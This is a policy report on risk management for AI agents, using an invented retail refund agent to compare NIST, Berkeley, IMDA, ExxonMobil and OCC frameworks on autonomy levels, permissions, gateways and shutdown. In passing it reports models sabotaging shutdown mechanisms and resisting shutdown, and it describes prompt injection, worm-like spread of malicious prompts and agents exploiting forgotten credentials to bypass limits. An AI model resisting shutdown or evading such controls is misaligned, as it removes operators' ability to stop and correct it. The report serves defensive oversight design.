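Such tests estimate how often an attack succeeds, while the loss from each success depends on the agent's permissions. If one attack in 200 succeeds, a fraudster who sends 1,000 fake receipts can expect five payments. Those payments would total at most $500 under the Stage 3 cap and $2,500 under the Stage 4 cap, even though the agent's test score is the same. The suggested actions don't include keeping the cap low. MS-2.7-001 lists "autonomous agents" as a threat alongside backdoors and model theft, so NIST seems to have had in mind agents that attack a company rather than ones it uses.

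**Data privacy.** A chatbot may reproduce personal details it memorised in training, or correctly guess sensitive facts about someone by combining scattered information. Most of the profile's privacy actions cover training data or the text and images a system generates. The refund agent needs names, addresses and payment details to do its job, so the danger is that it sends correct data to the wrong place.

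MP-4.1-009 suggests tools that detect personal data in generated output. If the retailer installs one only on the agent's replies to customers, it will miss personal data in a request the agent sends to a courier's system. Checking the agent's requests to tools as well would close part of the gap. The retailer would still have to decide whether the agent may open only the order in question or the whole customer database, and the profile has no action on that.

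The profile is most useful to the retailer on value chain and component integration. Under GV-4.2-003, an organisation includes third-party plugins, or add-on software, when it documents a system's impacts. MG-3.1-003 calls for a new risk assessment when a deployer uses a supplier's model for something the initial tests didn't cover. Other actions cover monitoring suppliers for unauthorised changes, rehearsing the response to a supplier's failure, and writing contracts that assign responsibility when a system changes over time. GV-6.2-006 allows for a fallback to manual processing.

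All this assumes that the organisation knows which components it has. It will know them if a person approves each new tool, as at Singapore's GovTech, which adds approved external tools a few at a time. If an agent can find and connect to tools by itself, the organisation's list of suppliers may be out of date within a day. NIST already considered it difficult to trace a fault to one of many components, and an incomplete list makes this harder.

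### What the profile leaves out

A retailer could carry out every relevant action in the profile and still let its agent pay refunds of $5,000 without approval.

The actions contain no advice on tool permissions or on delegation between agents. MS-2.7-005 mentions access controls, but as support for content provenance. Under MP-2.2-001, an organisation should document which data sources a system depends on and which other systems depend on it. That record is useful, but it doesn't establish whether one agent may hand work to another, or whose limits then apply. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $100, the most it is allowed to pay, and then asks a separate goodwill agent to pay the same customer another $100. Both agents have kept to their limits, but the customer has received $200 without anyone's approval.

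The profile's suggested actions also don't distinguish between output that a person can correct and an agent's action that nobody can reverse. GV-1.3-001 lists factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, including the potential for malicious use, dependencies on other IT systems and unreliable decisions. It doesn't include whether a mistake can be undone, although that is one of the first things to ask about an agent.

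Small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong once in 500 times, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. About 1% of five-step refunds would go wrong. For a 20-step job, such as arranging an exchange and claiming the postage from the courier, the failure rate would be almost 4%. The profile's warning against extrapolating from narrow tests (MS-2.5-001) applies here, but the profile has no advice on testing a whole sequence, which can produce a bad result even if each step looks reasonable.

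NIST acknowledges in an appendix that generative AI may need different levels of oversight, but doesn't define them. The profile uses the term "staged release" in MG-1.3-001 for how an organisation releases a model to the public, which is usually a developer's decision, not for how a deployer widens an agent's powers.

The AI RMF calls for a defined scope (MAP 3.3) and a procedure for human oversight (MAP 3.5), but the profile gives no specific advice on applying either to an agent. The profile therefore fits the refund agent best at Stage 1, when the agent only drafts decisions and is ordinary generative AI. Each later stage relies more on actions that the profile doesn't discuss.

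### The Berkeley profile for agents

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile to fill this gap. The profile keeps the four functions of the AI RMF and includes guidance under MAP 3.3 and MAP 3.5. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and their four co-authors argue that existing frameworks concentrate on the model, which is not enough when risk also comes from an agent's tools, its environment and other agents. PPC Land describes many of the profile's steps as mandatory, but an academic centre can only recommend them.

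The Berkeley researchers treat an agent's autonomy as a matter of degree and want oversight to increase with it. They define six levels, from L0, where a person controls everything directly, to L5, where the user only observes. For L4 and L5, they call for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

They recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent, for example, would be able only to read the order in question and pay refunds up to the current cap. If people cannot follow an agent's reasoning well enough, the researchers advise treating the agent as untrusted and confining it to a sealed-off environment with strict monitoring. They cite evidence that advanced models can resist shutdown, and hold that the potential for such behaviour justifies these precautions without presuming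 that the agent means harm.

For groups of agents, the Berkeley profile covers both design and testing. Organisations should have policies on what authority an agent may pass on and whether it may set its own sub-goals, and should split complex tasks to limit the harm one compromised agent can do. Agents can pass errors to one another, and PPC Land relays the further danger that a malicious prompt could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

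A deployer testing a group of agents should compare the group's results with those of single agents working on parts of the same task, with human performance where figures exist, and with the group's own past results. The deployer should also test under bad conditions, such as partial system failures, deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. The retailer would run its refund agent and its goodwill agent together on the same customers, then check the total each customer received.

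The Berkeley profile recommends real-time failure detection above all for agents that have wide powers and take high-stakes, irreversible actions. It also recommends human review of high-risk or unusual actions and human approval of any communication with the outside world. Taken literally, the last recommendation would prevent a customer service agent from answering any email on its own, so a retailer would probably require approval only for messages that make promises or disclose data.

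The researchers also propose three tiers of oversight. Automated monitors handle routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee takes the most critical cases. They recommend that companies buying agents write agent-specific safeguards into their contracts and use risk assessments that require disclosure of the agent's level of autonomy. The retailer could ask for both before it signs.

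A deployer can shut down part of an agent by removing only some of its powers. The refund agent, for example, could lose its power to pay refunds on its own but keep drafting decisions for staff. Certain events, such as an attempt to reach data outside the agent's scope, should stop the agent automatically, with a manual switch as the last resort. As in NIST's advice on MANAGE 2.4, the organisation should address the root cause before it restores the agent's powers.

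According to PPC Land, the researchers concede that many techniques for measuring these risks are immature, that definitions of agents and autonomy vary, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI. They also acknowledge that complete logs of an agent's actions can amount to surveillance of the people it deals with. The refund agent's logs, for instance, would record customers' complaints and purchases in detail, which is a reason to log only what safety and accountability require.

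### Would the Berkeley controls work?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agent risks but criticizes its controls. The article promotes a competing catalogue of 48 controls, so its author has an interest in finding fault, but the objections are specific enough to judge.

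Under MAP 3.5, the Berkeley profile recommends that a person review the agent's work at checkpoints, which come after a set time without supervision, after a set number of calls to other software, or when a request falls outside the agent's scope. The article objects that the agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then. If the refund agent makes five calls per refund and the checkpoint comes after 50, it can pay ten refunds, worth up to $1,000, before anyone looks. A rule requiring approval before any payment above a limit would trigger a review sooner.

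This criticism is right about checkpoints but goes too far if applied to the whole profile, because PPC Land also describes measures that apply before an agent acts, including validation of its plan. A deployer can require approval before payments and use checkpoints for long stretches of harmless work, such as searching order records.

The article makes a stronger case about shutdown. An agent may have given tasks and access keys to other agents, which can continue after the first agent stops. In the words of Stanford Law School, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." If the retailer switches off the refund agent while the goodwill agent is still working through a list of customers it received earlier, the payments continue. A shutdown drill therefore has to include every agent that could be holding delegated work, and the retailer should be able to cancel the keys those agents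 use. The article also notes that the Berkeley researchers cite tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Such tests don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary business use, but they are a good reason to put the switch in the payment system, where the agent can't access it.

The remaining objection is that fixed permissions cannot contain an agent that changes its plans, chooses its own tools and asks for more access. This is less convincing, because a payment system that rejects anything above $100 will do so whatever the agent has planned. Fixed permissions fail when the agent can get them changed, for instance because a busy administrator grants every request, or when many permitted actions together produce a result nobody intended. The article's remedies include a filter that checks each action against an approved list and a limiter on frequency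 and spending. Both could work alongside fixed permissions, and the limiter would catch a long run of $100 refunds that the cap alone would allow.

### What NIST has under way for agents

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme on agents run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and research on agent identity and security. In early 2026 the Center asked the public for input on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the work on identity in a series of NIST blog posts.

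A set of control overlays may give deployers the most practical help. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as rules on who may use a system and what it must log. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, two of which are single-agent and multi-agent systems. The name changed in October 2026 to follow the executive order on "super intelligence".

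Two further projects deal with cybersecurity. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document from the AI RMF. It covers the security of AI systems and both attacks and defences that use AI. NIST (2026) has drafted a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents and ways to reduce the harm. The taxonomy would give the retailer and its vendor common names for the attacks that a test should include.

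| NIST's work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final since July 2024 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Running since February 2026 |
| Control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Announced; no draft listed on 20 October 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| Taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102) | Draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December |
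| AI RMF profile for agents | No sign of one |

Deployers should not count on getting the agent overlays early. In a January outline, NIST (2026) put them last in a series of five volumes and expected to finish the series in 2027. It planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter (ending in June) of fiscal year 2026. On 20 October the project's page still listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the series seems to be running late. The Cyber AI Profile has moved slowly too. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in November the *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", after three working sessions in the spring.

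Even finished overlays would address only part of a deployer's question. NIST designs them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which would help the retailer keep fraudsters out of its payment system. But an agent with good security could still misread the returns policy and overpay honest customers.

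## How can an agent's autonomy be divided into levels?

Researchers and companies have proposed many scales of autonomy for AI agents, most with four to six levels. Some rank how involved a person is, others rank how capable the agent is, and a recent framework from ExxonMobil rates an agent's capability and its permissions separately. A deployer can use any of these scales to describe a deployment stage, but a level affects what the agent can do only once someone builds it into the agent's accounts, spending limits and approval steps.

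The idea of dividing autonomy into levels is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment.

### Scales based on the person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. IMDA cites the paper but uses four degrees of human involvement, roughly merging the collaborator and consultant levels into one.

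| Level and user's role (Feng and colleagues) | Who plans and acts | Nearest degree in IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over | Agent and human collaborate |
| L3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Agent and human collaborate |
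| L4, approver | The agent works alone but needs approval in specified risky situations | Agent operates, human approves |
| L5, observer | The agent works alone while the user monitors it | Agent operates, human observes |

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep one agent's model, tools and computer the same and change only the user's role. Because the level depends on that role, a better model would not by itself move the agent up a level. In each example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. At L3, the agent does the research and asks which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no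 way to take over the work.

IMDA's degrees are easier to turn into rules because they are defined by which actions need approval. At the lowest degree, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, it needs none, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

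These degrees capture only part of what IMDA means by autonomy, which also depends on the agent's instructions. Suppose two refund agents need approval for the same payments. One follows a fixed procedure, while the other decides which records to check and in what order. The second has more autonomy and is harder to predict, but both have the same degree of human involvement.

Feng and colleagues' scale is hard to apply to customer service for a different reason. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for the invented refund agent is the customer. But at Stage 2 an employee, not the customer, approves every payment, so the agent's level depends on whose role the retailer rates. The retailer should rate the role of its staff, since only they can stop a payment.

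The same level name can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. At its level 2, the AI is a consultant that gives substantive help when a person asks. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the agent leads and the user is the consultant. A vendor that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either, so a contract should name the scale as well as the level.

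### The comparison with self-driving cars

SAE J3016, the best-known scale of automation, defines levels of driving automation. The TrustX framework cites it as an example of how levels can anchor regulation and industry practice. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) also compare their four stages of agent autonomy to these driving levels. An assisted agent gives recommendations, and a collaborative one shares planning and execution with people. Under supervised autonomy, an agent carries out limited tasks subject to human review. Under governed autonomy, it has more freedom within auditable policies. Cheng and colleagues want each move between stages to depend on demonstrated reliability, but their example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is hypothetical.

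The comparison with cars is useful for the idea of increasing autonomy in steps, but less so for deciding what a particular agent may do, because a car has one job and an agent's job depends on its tools. One agent might search a library catalogue while another at the same level pays invoices, and their mistakes would have very different consequences.

It can also mislead about responsibility. interface's *AI Agent Classification* describes how the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from a vehicle's occupant to manufacturers or software developers at certain levels of autonomy. It argues that responsibility for agents should likewise shift towards developers when higher autonomy severely limits the user's control. That makes sense for a customer who has no say in how an agent works, but the retailer chooses to remove the approval step and can put it back.

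### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that autonomy scales modelled on those for driving automation often combine technical ability and permission in a single progression. Their alternative comes from ExxonMobil, which reviews AI projects with a process built on NIST's AI RMF. Over two years, the company found that this process worked well for generative AI and older machine learning but lacked a way to assign autonomy to agents.

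Zheng and colleagues compare agents with employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need a manager's approval. They therefore rate an agent twice, once for what it can do (C1 to C5) and once for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out a single, limited task when a person calls it |
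| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each action |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

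At A3, each action must have human approval, be reversible, or have some other way to limit the harm. At A4, an action may be consequential and irreversible, so safety depends mainly on the goals and limits people set before the agent starts. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

The decision procedure has four steps:

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the whole system. If several agents work together, they rate the combination, which may be more capable than any one of its parts.
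2. The capability rating sets a ceiling on autonomy. A C3 system, for example, may have no more than A3.
3. Reviewers consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. They then ask, "Is the risk acceptable?"
4. If it isn't, they consider a lower level of autonomy. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the application before deploying it.

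The third step largely determines the result, and the paper leaves each organisation to carry it out using its own method of rating risk. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires. A company that accepts more risk can therefore reach a more permissive result, as it can under NIST's framework.

The paper applies the scales to two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervising agent sends each request to specialised agents that look for gaps, examine logs and run repairs. Each specialised agent rates C3, but together they can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, so the system rates C4.

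ExxonMobil allows it only A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 acceptable because staff can check the output against known data, each agent's chain of reasoning is short, and the repairs are reversible. Reversibility helps somewhat less with silent errors, since staff must find them before they can reverse them.

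The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It rates C3 but has only A2, so it gives advice and engineers take every action. Engineers often have no independent answer to check its output against, and interpreting the results takes engineering judgement. They also can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

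These cases illustrate the framework but are not a controlled test of it, though the paper presents them as evidence that it is effective. Zheng and colleagues do not report error rates or incidents at the chosen levels, or compare those levels with others. They want different reviewers to reach consistent ratings but leave the study of how ratings vary to future work. The cases do show that a company can deliberately give a system less autonomy than it is technically able to exercise.

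The ceiling in the second step is harder to defend. Suppose the retailer uses simple software to refund any unopened item that the warehouse scans. The software would probably rate C1, so ExxonMobil's table would limit it to A1, and a person would have to start each refund. But software that follows one rule may be safer to run unsupervised than a more capable agent that interprets customers' messages. Feng and colleagues hold that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues say something similar in their text, although their table makes no exception for such tasks.

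### The refund agent on two scales

The table places the invented refund agent on IMDA's scale and on ExxonMobil's scale of allowed autonomy. The placements are a matter of judgement, especially for the last two stages.

| Stage | IMDA's degree of involvement | ExxonMobil's allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts decisions | Agent proposes, human operates | A2 |
| 2. Pays after approval | Agent and human collaborate | A3 |
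| 3. Pays up to $100 alone | Agent operates, human approves | A3 or A4 |
| 4. Pays up to $500 alone | Agent operates, human approves | A3 or A4 |

The scales differ most on Stage 3. On IMDA's scale, the move from Stage 2 is clearly a step up, because the agent now needs approval only for payments above a set amount. It may not be a step up on ExxonMobil's scale. A3 covers actions taken without approval if something else limits the harm, and the retailer could argue that its $100 cap and automatic stop do so. But Stage 3 also fits the description of A4, because nobody approves the small payments and the retailer cannot reverse them.

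Whether Stage 3 is rated A3 or A4 could decide whether the refund agent may enter it. The agent reasons, plans and uses tools on a task that the retailer has defined, so it probably rates C3. If Stage 3 counts as A4, the ceiling rules out that stage, however good the test results are. If it counts as A3, the agent may proceed and its official level stays the same. A company that holds reviews only when the level changes would then not review the agent before it started paying small refunds without approval.

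Stages 3 and 4 have the same autonomy level on both scales, because they use the same form of approval and differ only in the cap. Yet the higher cap could more than double the sum at risk, so a gate can't depend on the autonomy level alone.

For the same reason, a single ladder is a poor guide to which of two agents needs more care. The retailer might also have an agent that drafts supplier contracts for a lawyer. It is far more capable than the refund agent, but it cannot sign or send anything. A bad draft does little harm if the lawyer catches the error, whereas a wrong refund loses money as soon as the agent pays it. The drafting agent can still cause harm, since its advice may mislead the lawyer and it may handle confidential prices. But its greater capability is a poor measure of how much harm it can do alone.

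Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate two attributes, impact and oversight, by inspecting the code that runs an agent. A deployer can use this method before launch to check whether the code contains an approval step. The method could miss controls outside that code, such as a spending cap in the payment system. Feng and colleagues instead propose evaluating an agent while a user works with it. Ordinary benchmarks measure how well an agent completes a task alone, so they don't show how much help it would ask for if someone were available.

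### Turning a level into permissions

An autonomy level limits what an agent can do only if the systems the agent uses enforce it. For example, a retailer's policy could require human approval at Stage 2, but the agent could still pay anyone unless the payment system rejected unapproved payments. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and is building automatic policy enforcement into the gateway that the agents' requests pass through. MSD will not enable the higher levels until that enforcement is in place.

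The first requirement is **a separate identity**, so that other systems can tell the agent apart from the people it works for. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that people commonly share their passwords and other credentials with agents. If the refund agent logs in as an employee, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the log will record its payments as the employee's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

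IMDA adds that an organisation should record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person, and keep a central register of agents and their permissions. The retailer could use the register to find agents that still have access to payments after their projects end. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may approve refunds of up to $200 could not authorise the agent to refund $500.

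An identity can also cover the agent's software. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check these identities at every critical operation. If a vendor replaced the refund agent's model without telling the retailer, the signature would no longer match and the payment system could block the refund.

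**Limited credentials.** NIST also warns against long-lived access keys that work for anyone who holds them. Such keys often give broad access, and people leave them in files and logs. NIST recommends credentials that grant narrow permissions and work only with the intended system. It points to existing standards for this, including OAuth 2.0, a common way to give software limited access to an account. One extension lets software request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category, and another ties a credential to its rightful holder so that a thief can't simply reuse it.

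For the refund agent, the gate between Stage 2 and Stage 3 could then be a change to a short list of permissions. The figures below are invented.

| Permission | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own, registered to the head of customer service | The same |
| Order records | Read the order in the current request | The same |
| Payments | None without a person's approval | Up to $100 in total per order, with approval for more |
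| Refunds paid alone | None | At most 2,250 a day |
| Expiry | End of the day | The same |

The per-order limit stops the agent from splitting a $180 refund into two payments of $90. The daily limit is the most that the retailer's $900 tolerance allows, and the system automatically sends any requests beyond it to staff.

A company can write spending limits into an agent's credential. One example in IMDA's framework is the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer, which is the total base salary plus a margin. Hardware enforces the spending limit. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, so an attacker who tricks it can't make it reveal them.

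**A gateway that holds actions.** The retailer also needs a way to hold a $300 refund until a person approves it. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks that each request has the right format, that the user has permission, and that the action stays within the right part of the business. It also checks how risky the action is and whether it repeats an earlier one. The gateway carries out the action and records the result only after these checks. If the risk is too high, the request stays in a "pending approval" state until someone decides, even if the system restarts.

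Pan and Hou compared versions of their system on 537 real tasks from a platform for businesses with several brands and locations. A single agent without these controls carried out high-risk operations without review at a rate of 12.8%, compared with 0.5% for the full system. Removing only the separate AI reviewer, which checks plans before execution, raised the full system's rate to 6.3%. A gateway holds only the actions it classifies as risky, so it works best with clear rules such as "any refund above $100". The results come from the developers' own platform, and the difference between 12.8% and 0.5% reflects several changes at once.

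They call it "architecturally impossible" for an agent to bypass the gateway, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. The retailer should therefore remove old payment keys before Stage 2 and check that the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway.

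NIST warns that holding too many actions for approval can cause "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex to keep the work moving. A deployer can then rely less on its approvers. One remedy NIST mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if the approver is unreachable. A customer may then have to wait until morning for a refund, but that is usually better than an unapproved payment.

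**Limits in the prompt.** The alternative is to write the limit in the agent's instructions, for example "Never pay more than $100 without approval." The agent may follow that instruction thousands of times and still break it because it misreads a case or receives a prompt injection. Pan and Hou describe an agent that is told to update one brand's training materials but also changes another brand's. If the agent has permission to change only the first brand's materials, the system rejects the other changes, whatever the model has concluded.

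Instructions are still useful because some rules are difficult to express as permissions. A payment system can check $120 against a $100 limit, but it can't judge whether a customer's photograph shows a worn shoe or a faulty one. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work best where fixed rules can't define the risk. The retailer can let the agent judge the photograph and use the payment system to limit the loss if the agent is wrong.

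In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include. One possibility, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*, is to use that information to control an agent's range of action, from needing human approval to acting autonomously. An agent's autonomy level could then be part of the identity that other systems check. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST is still developing its guidance and plans further publications, but deployers can already use existing standards for separate identities and narrow permissions.

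## How should the risk of a task limit an agent's autonomy?

A payment system can enforce a $100 limit on the refunds an agent pays, but someone first has to decide whether the agent should pay refunds at all and whether $100 is the right limit. Three official publications from 2026 address these decisions. The US supervisor of national banks and Singapore's IMDA would let an agent do more on its own as the controls around it improve. Six security agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

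### Consequences before sophistication

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. The bulletin, which uses the new federal term "super intelligence", is a framework for examiners who inspect how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, because the OCC's existing principles on model risk don't cover them.

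The OCC's framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of the framework's advice therefore concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks can still use it to learn what examiners may consider, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

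The main principle is that controls could grow stronger with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. A use with serious consequences may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent checking and better arrangements for recovery. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

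The OCC's principle differs from ExxonMobil's procedure, in which an agent's capability sets a ceiling on its autonomy. Under the OCC's principle, the retailer in the invented example would ask what its software can do with the payment system, regardless of whether the software follows one fixed rule or reasons about each request. The software's sophistication alone wouldn't change how much autonomy it gets.

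Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could use to classify a system:

- the consequence of its decisions
- reversibility
- customer and financial impact
- autonomy
- data sensitivity
- explainability
- provenance, or where the system and its data come from
- the scope of its permissions
- interdependencies with other systems

A bank may rate the risk of each use before deployment and again after a material change. For the refund agent, a higher payment cap would surely count as a material change, as would a new model from the vendor.

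The third part of the framework defines risk tiers and gives a method for sorting uses into them. The OCC labels both the definitions and the method "illustrative", so a bank can combine the factors differently.

The rating is one of six pillars, which the OCC calls purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For the refund agent, they would cover what the agent may pay, what a wrong payment would cost, what prevents one, who watches the agent, how the retailer recovers from a failure, and how the retailer knows that the controls still work. Under oversight, Morrison Foerster mentions "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", which resemble the gates in a staged deployment. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

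The supervisor also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent makes a bad loan, that is a credit risk, and if it sends a payment twice, that is an operational risk. One practical advantage is that the people who already manage those risks remain responsible for them when an agent takes over part of the work.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

IMDA addresses its framework to any organisation that deploys agents. Version 1.5, which it published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, has four dimensions:

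1. Assess the risks and set limits on them before deployment.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls and processes, including tests and monitoring.
4. Give end users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

The second dimension divides the work among teams. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and which data the agents may reach. Product teams build and test the agents, security teams set basic safeguards and try to break them, and users report problems. IMDA wants organisations to work through the dimensions again as they learn. If monitoring finds something unusual, the deployer revisits its risk assessment and may tighten the limits.

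For the risk assessment, IMDA offers a non-exhaustive list of factors that affect the impact of a failure or its likelihood.

| Factor | Affects | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the task | Impact | The agent carries out financial transactions instead of summarising meetings |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | It handles personal data, especially if it remembers them between sessions |
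| Scope of actions | Impact | It can change records as well as read them, or has many tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | It emails outsiders or enters into contracts |
| Access to external systems | Both | It can leak data to them, and they can expose it to attacks |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps instead of following a procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | It has to apply a nuanced policy |
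| Outside provider | Likelihood | The vendor reveals little about how the agent works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents hand work to one another |

Keeping the two lists apart helps a deployer choose controls. A fixed procedure makes mistakes less likely, while a payment cap limits the loss from each one. If a stricter procedure halves the refund agent's 1% error rate, the expected loss falls from $720 a day to $360. The $100 cap doesn't change the error rate, but it still applies if the procedure fails completely.

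Past error rates are poor predictors of attacks because attackers choose when and how to act. IMDA therefore recommends threat modelling, in which a team works out the specific steps an attacker could take, and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the system. At the retailer, the team would trace the text of an emailed receipt from the inbox to the payment request. If that text can influence the amount or the recipient without being checked along the way, the team needs to add a check.

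IMDA accepts that some tasks don't suit an agent and may be better handled by a fixed workflow. For other tasks, the deployer limits the agent's tools, its freedom to choose its own steps and the damage it can do when it malfunctions. Where a limit depends on the model's own behaviour, the deployer should add monitoring or human review. The deployer then decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk, and IMDA sets no numerical threshold for that decision.

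### Three tiers at a software company

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, sorted its own IT requests into three tiers before letting an agent handle them. IMDA describes how the company assigned each type of request to a tier by scoring it on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
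|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

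In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits selected cases biweekly. Dayos considers this oversight enough because staff can correct any Tier 1 error without lasting damage.

That is easier to believe for a password reset than for an access request. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, an administrator can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read the files. The user's confirmation doesn't help much either, since someone who receives too much access has little reason to object. When an organization assigns tasks to risk tiers, it should consider whether it can reverse an action's effects as well as the action itself.

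Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is good evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but it doesn't include error rates for any tier, so it is weak evidence that Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

The refund agent's small refunds don't meet the "fully reversible" condition of Tier 1, because the retailer can't reverse the payment, even though a $40 mistake is hardly severe. They fit Tier 2 better, where a person approves each action, as in Stage 2 of the retailer's plan. To reach Stage 3, the retailer would have to argue that a low enough cap makes up for the payments being irreversible.

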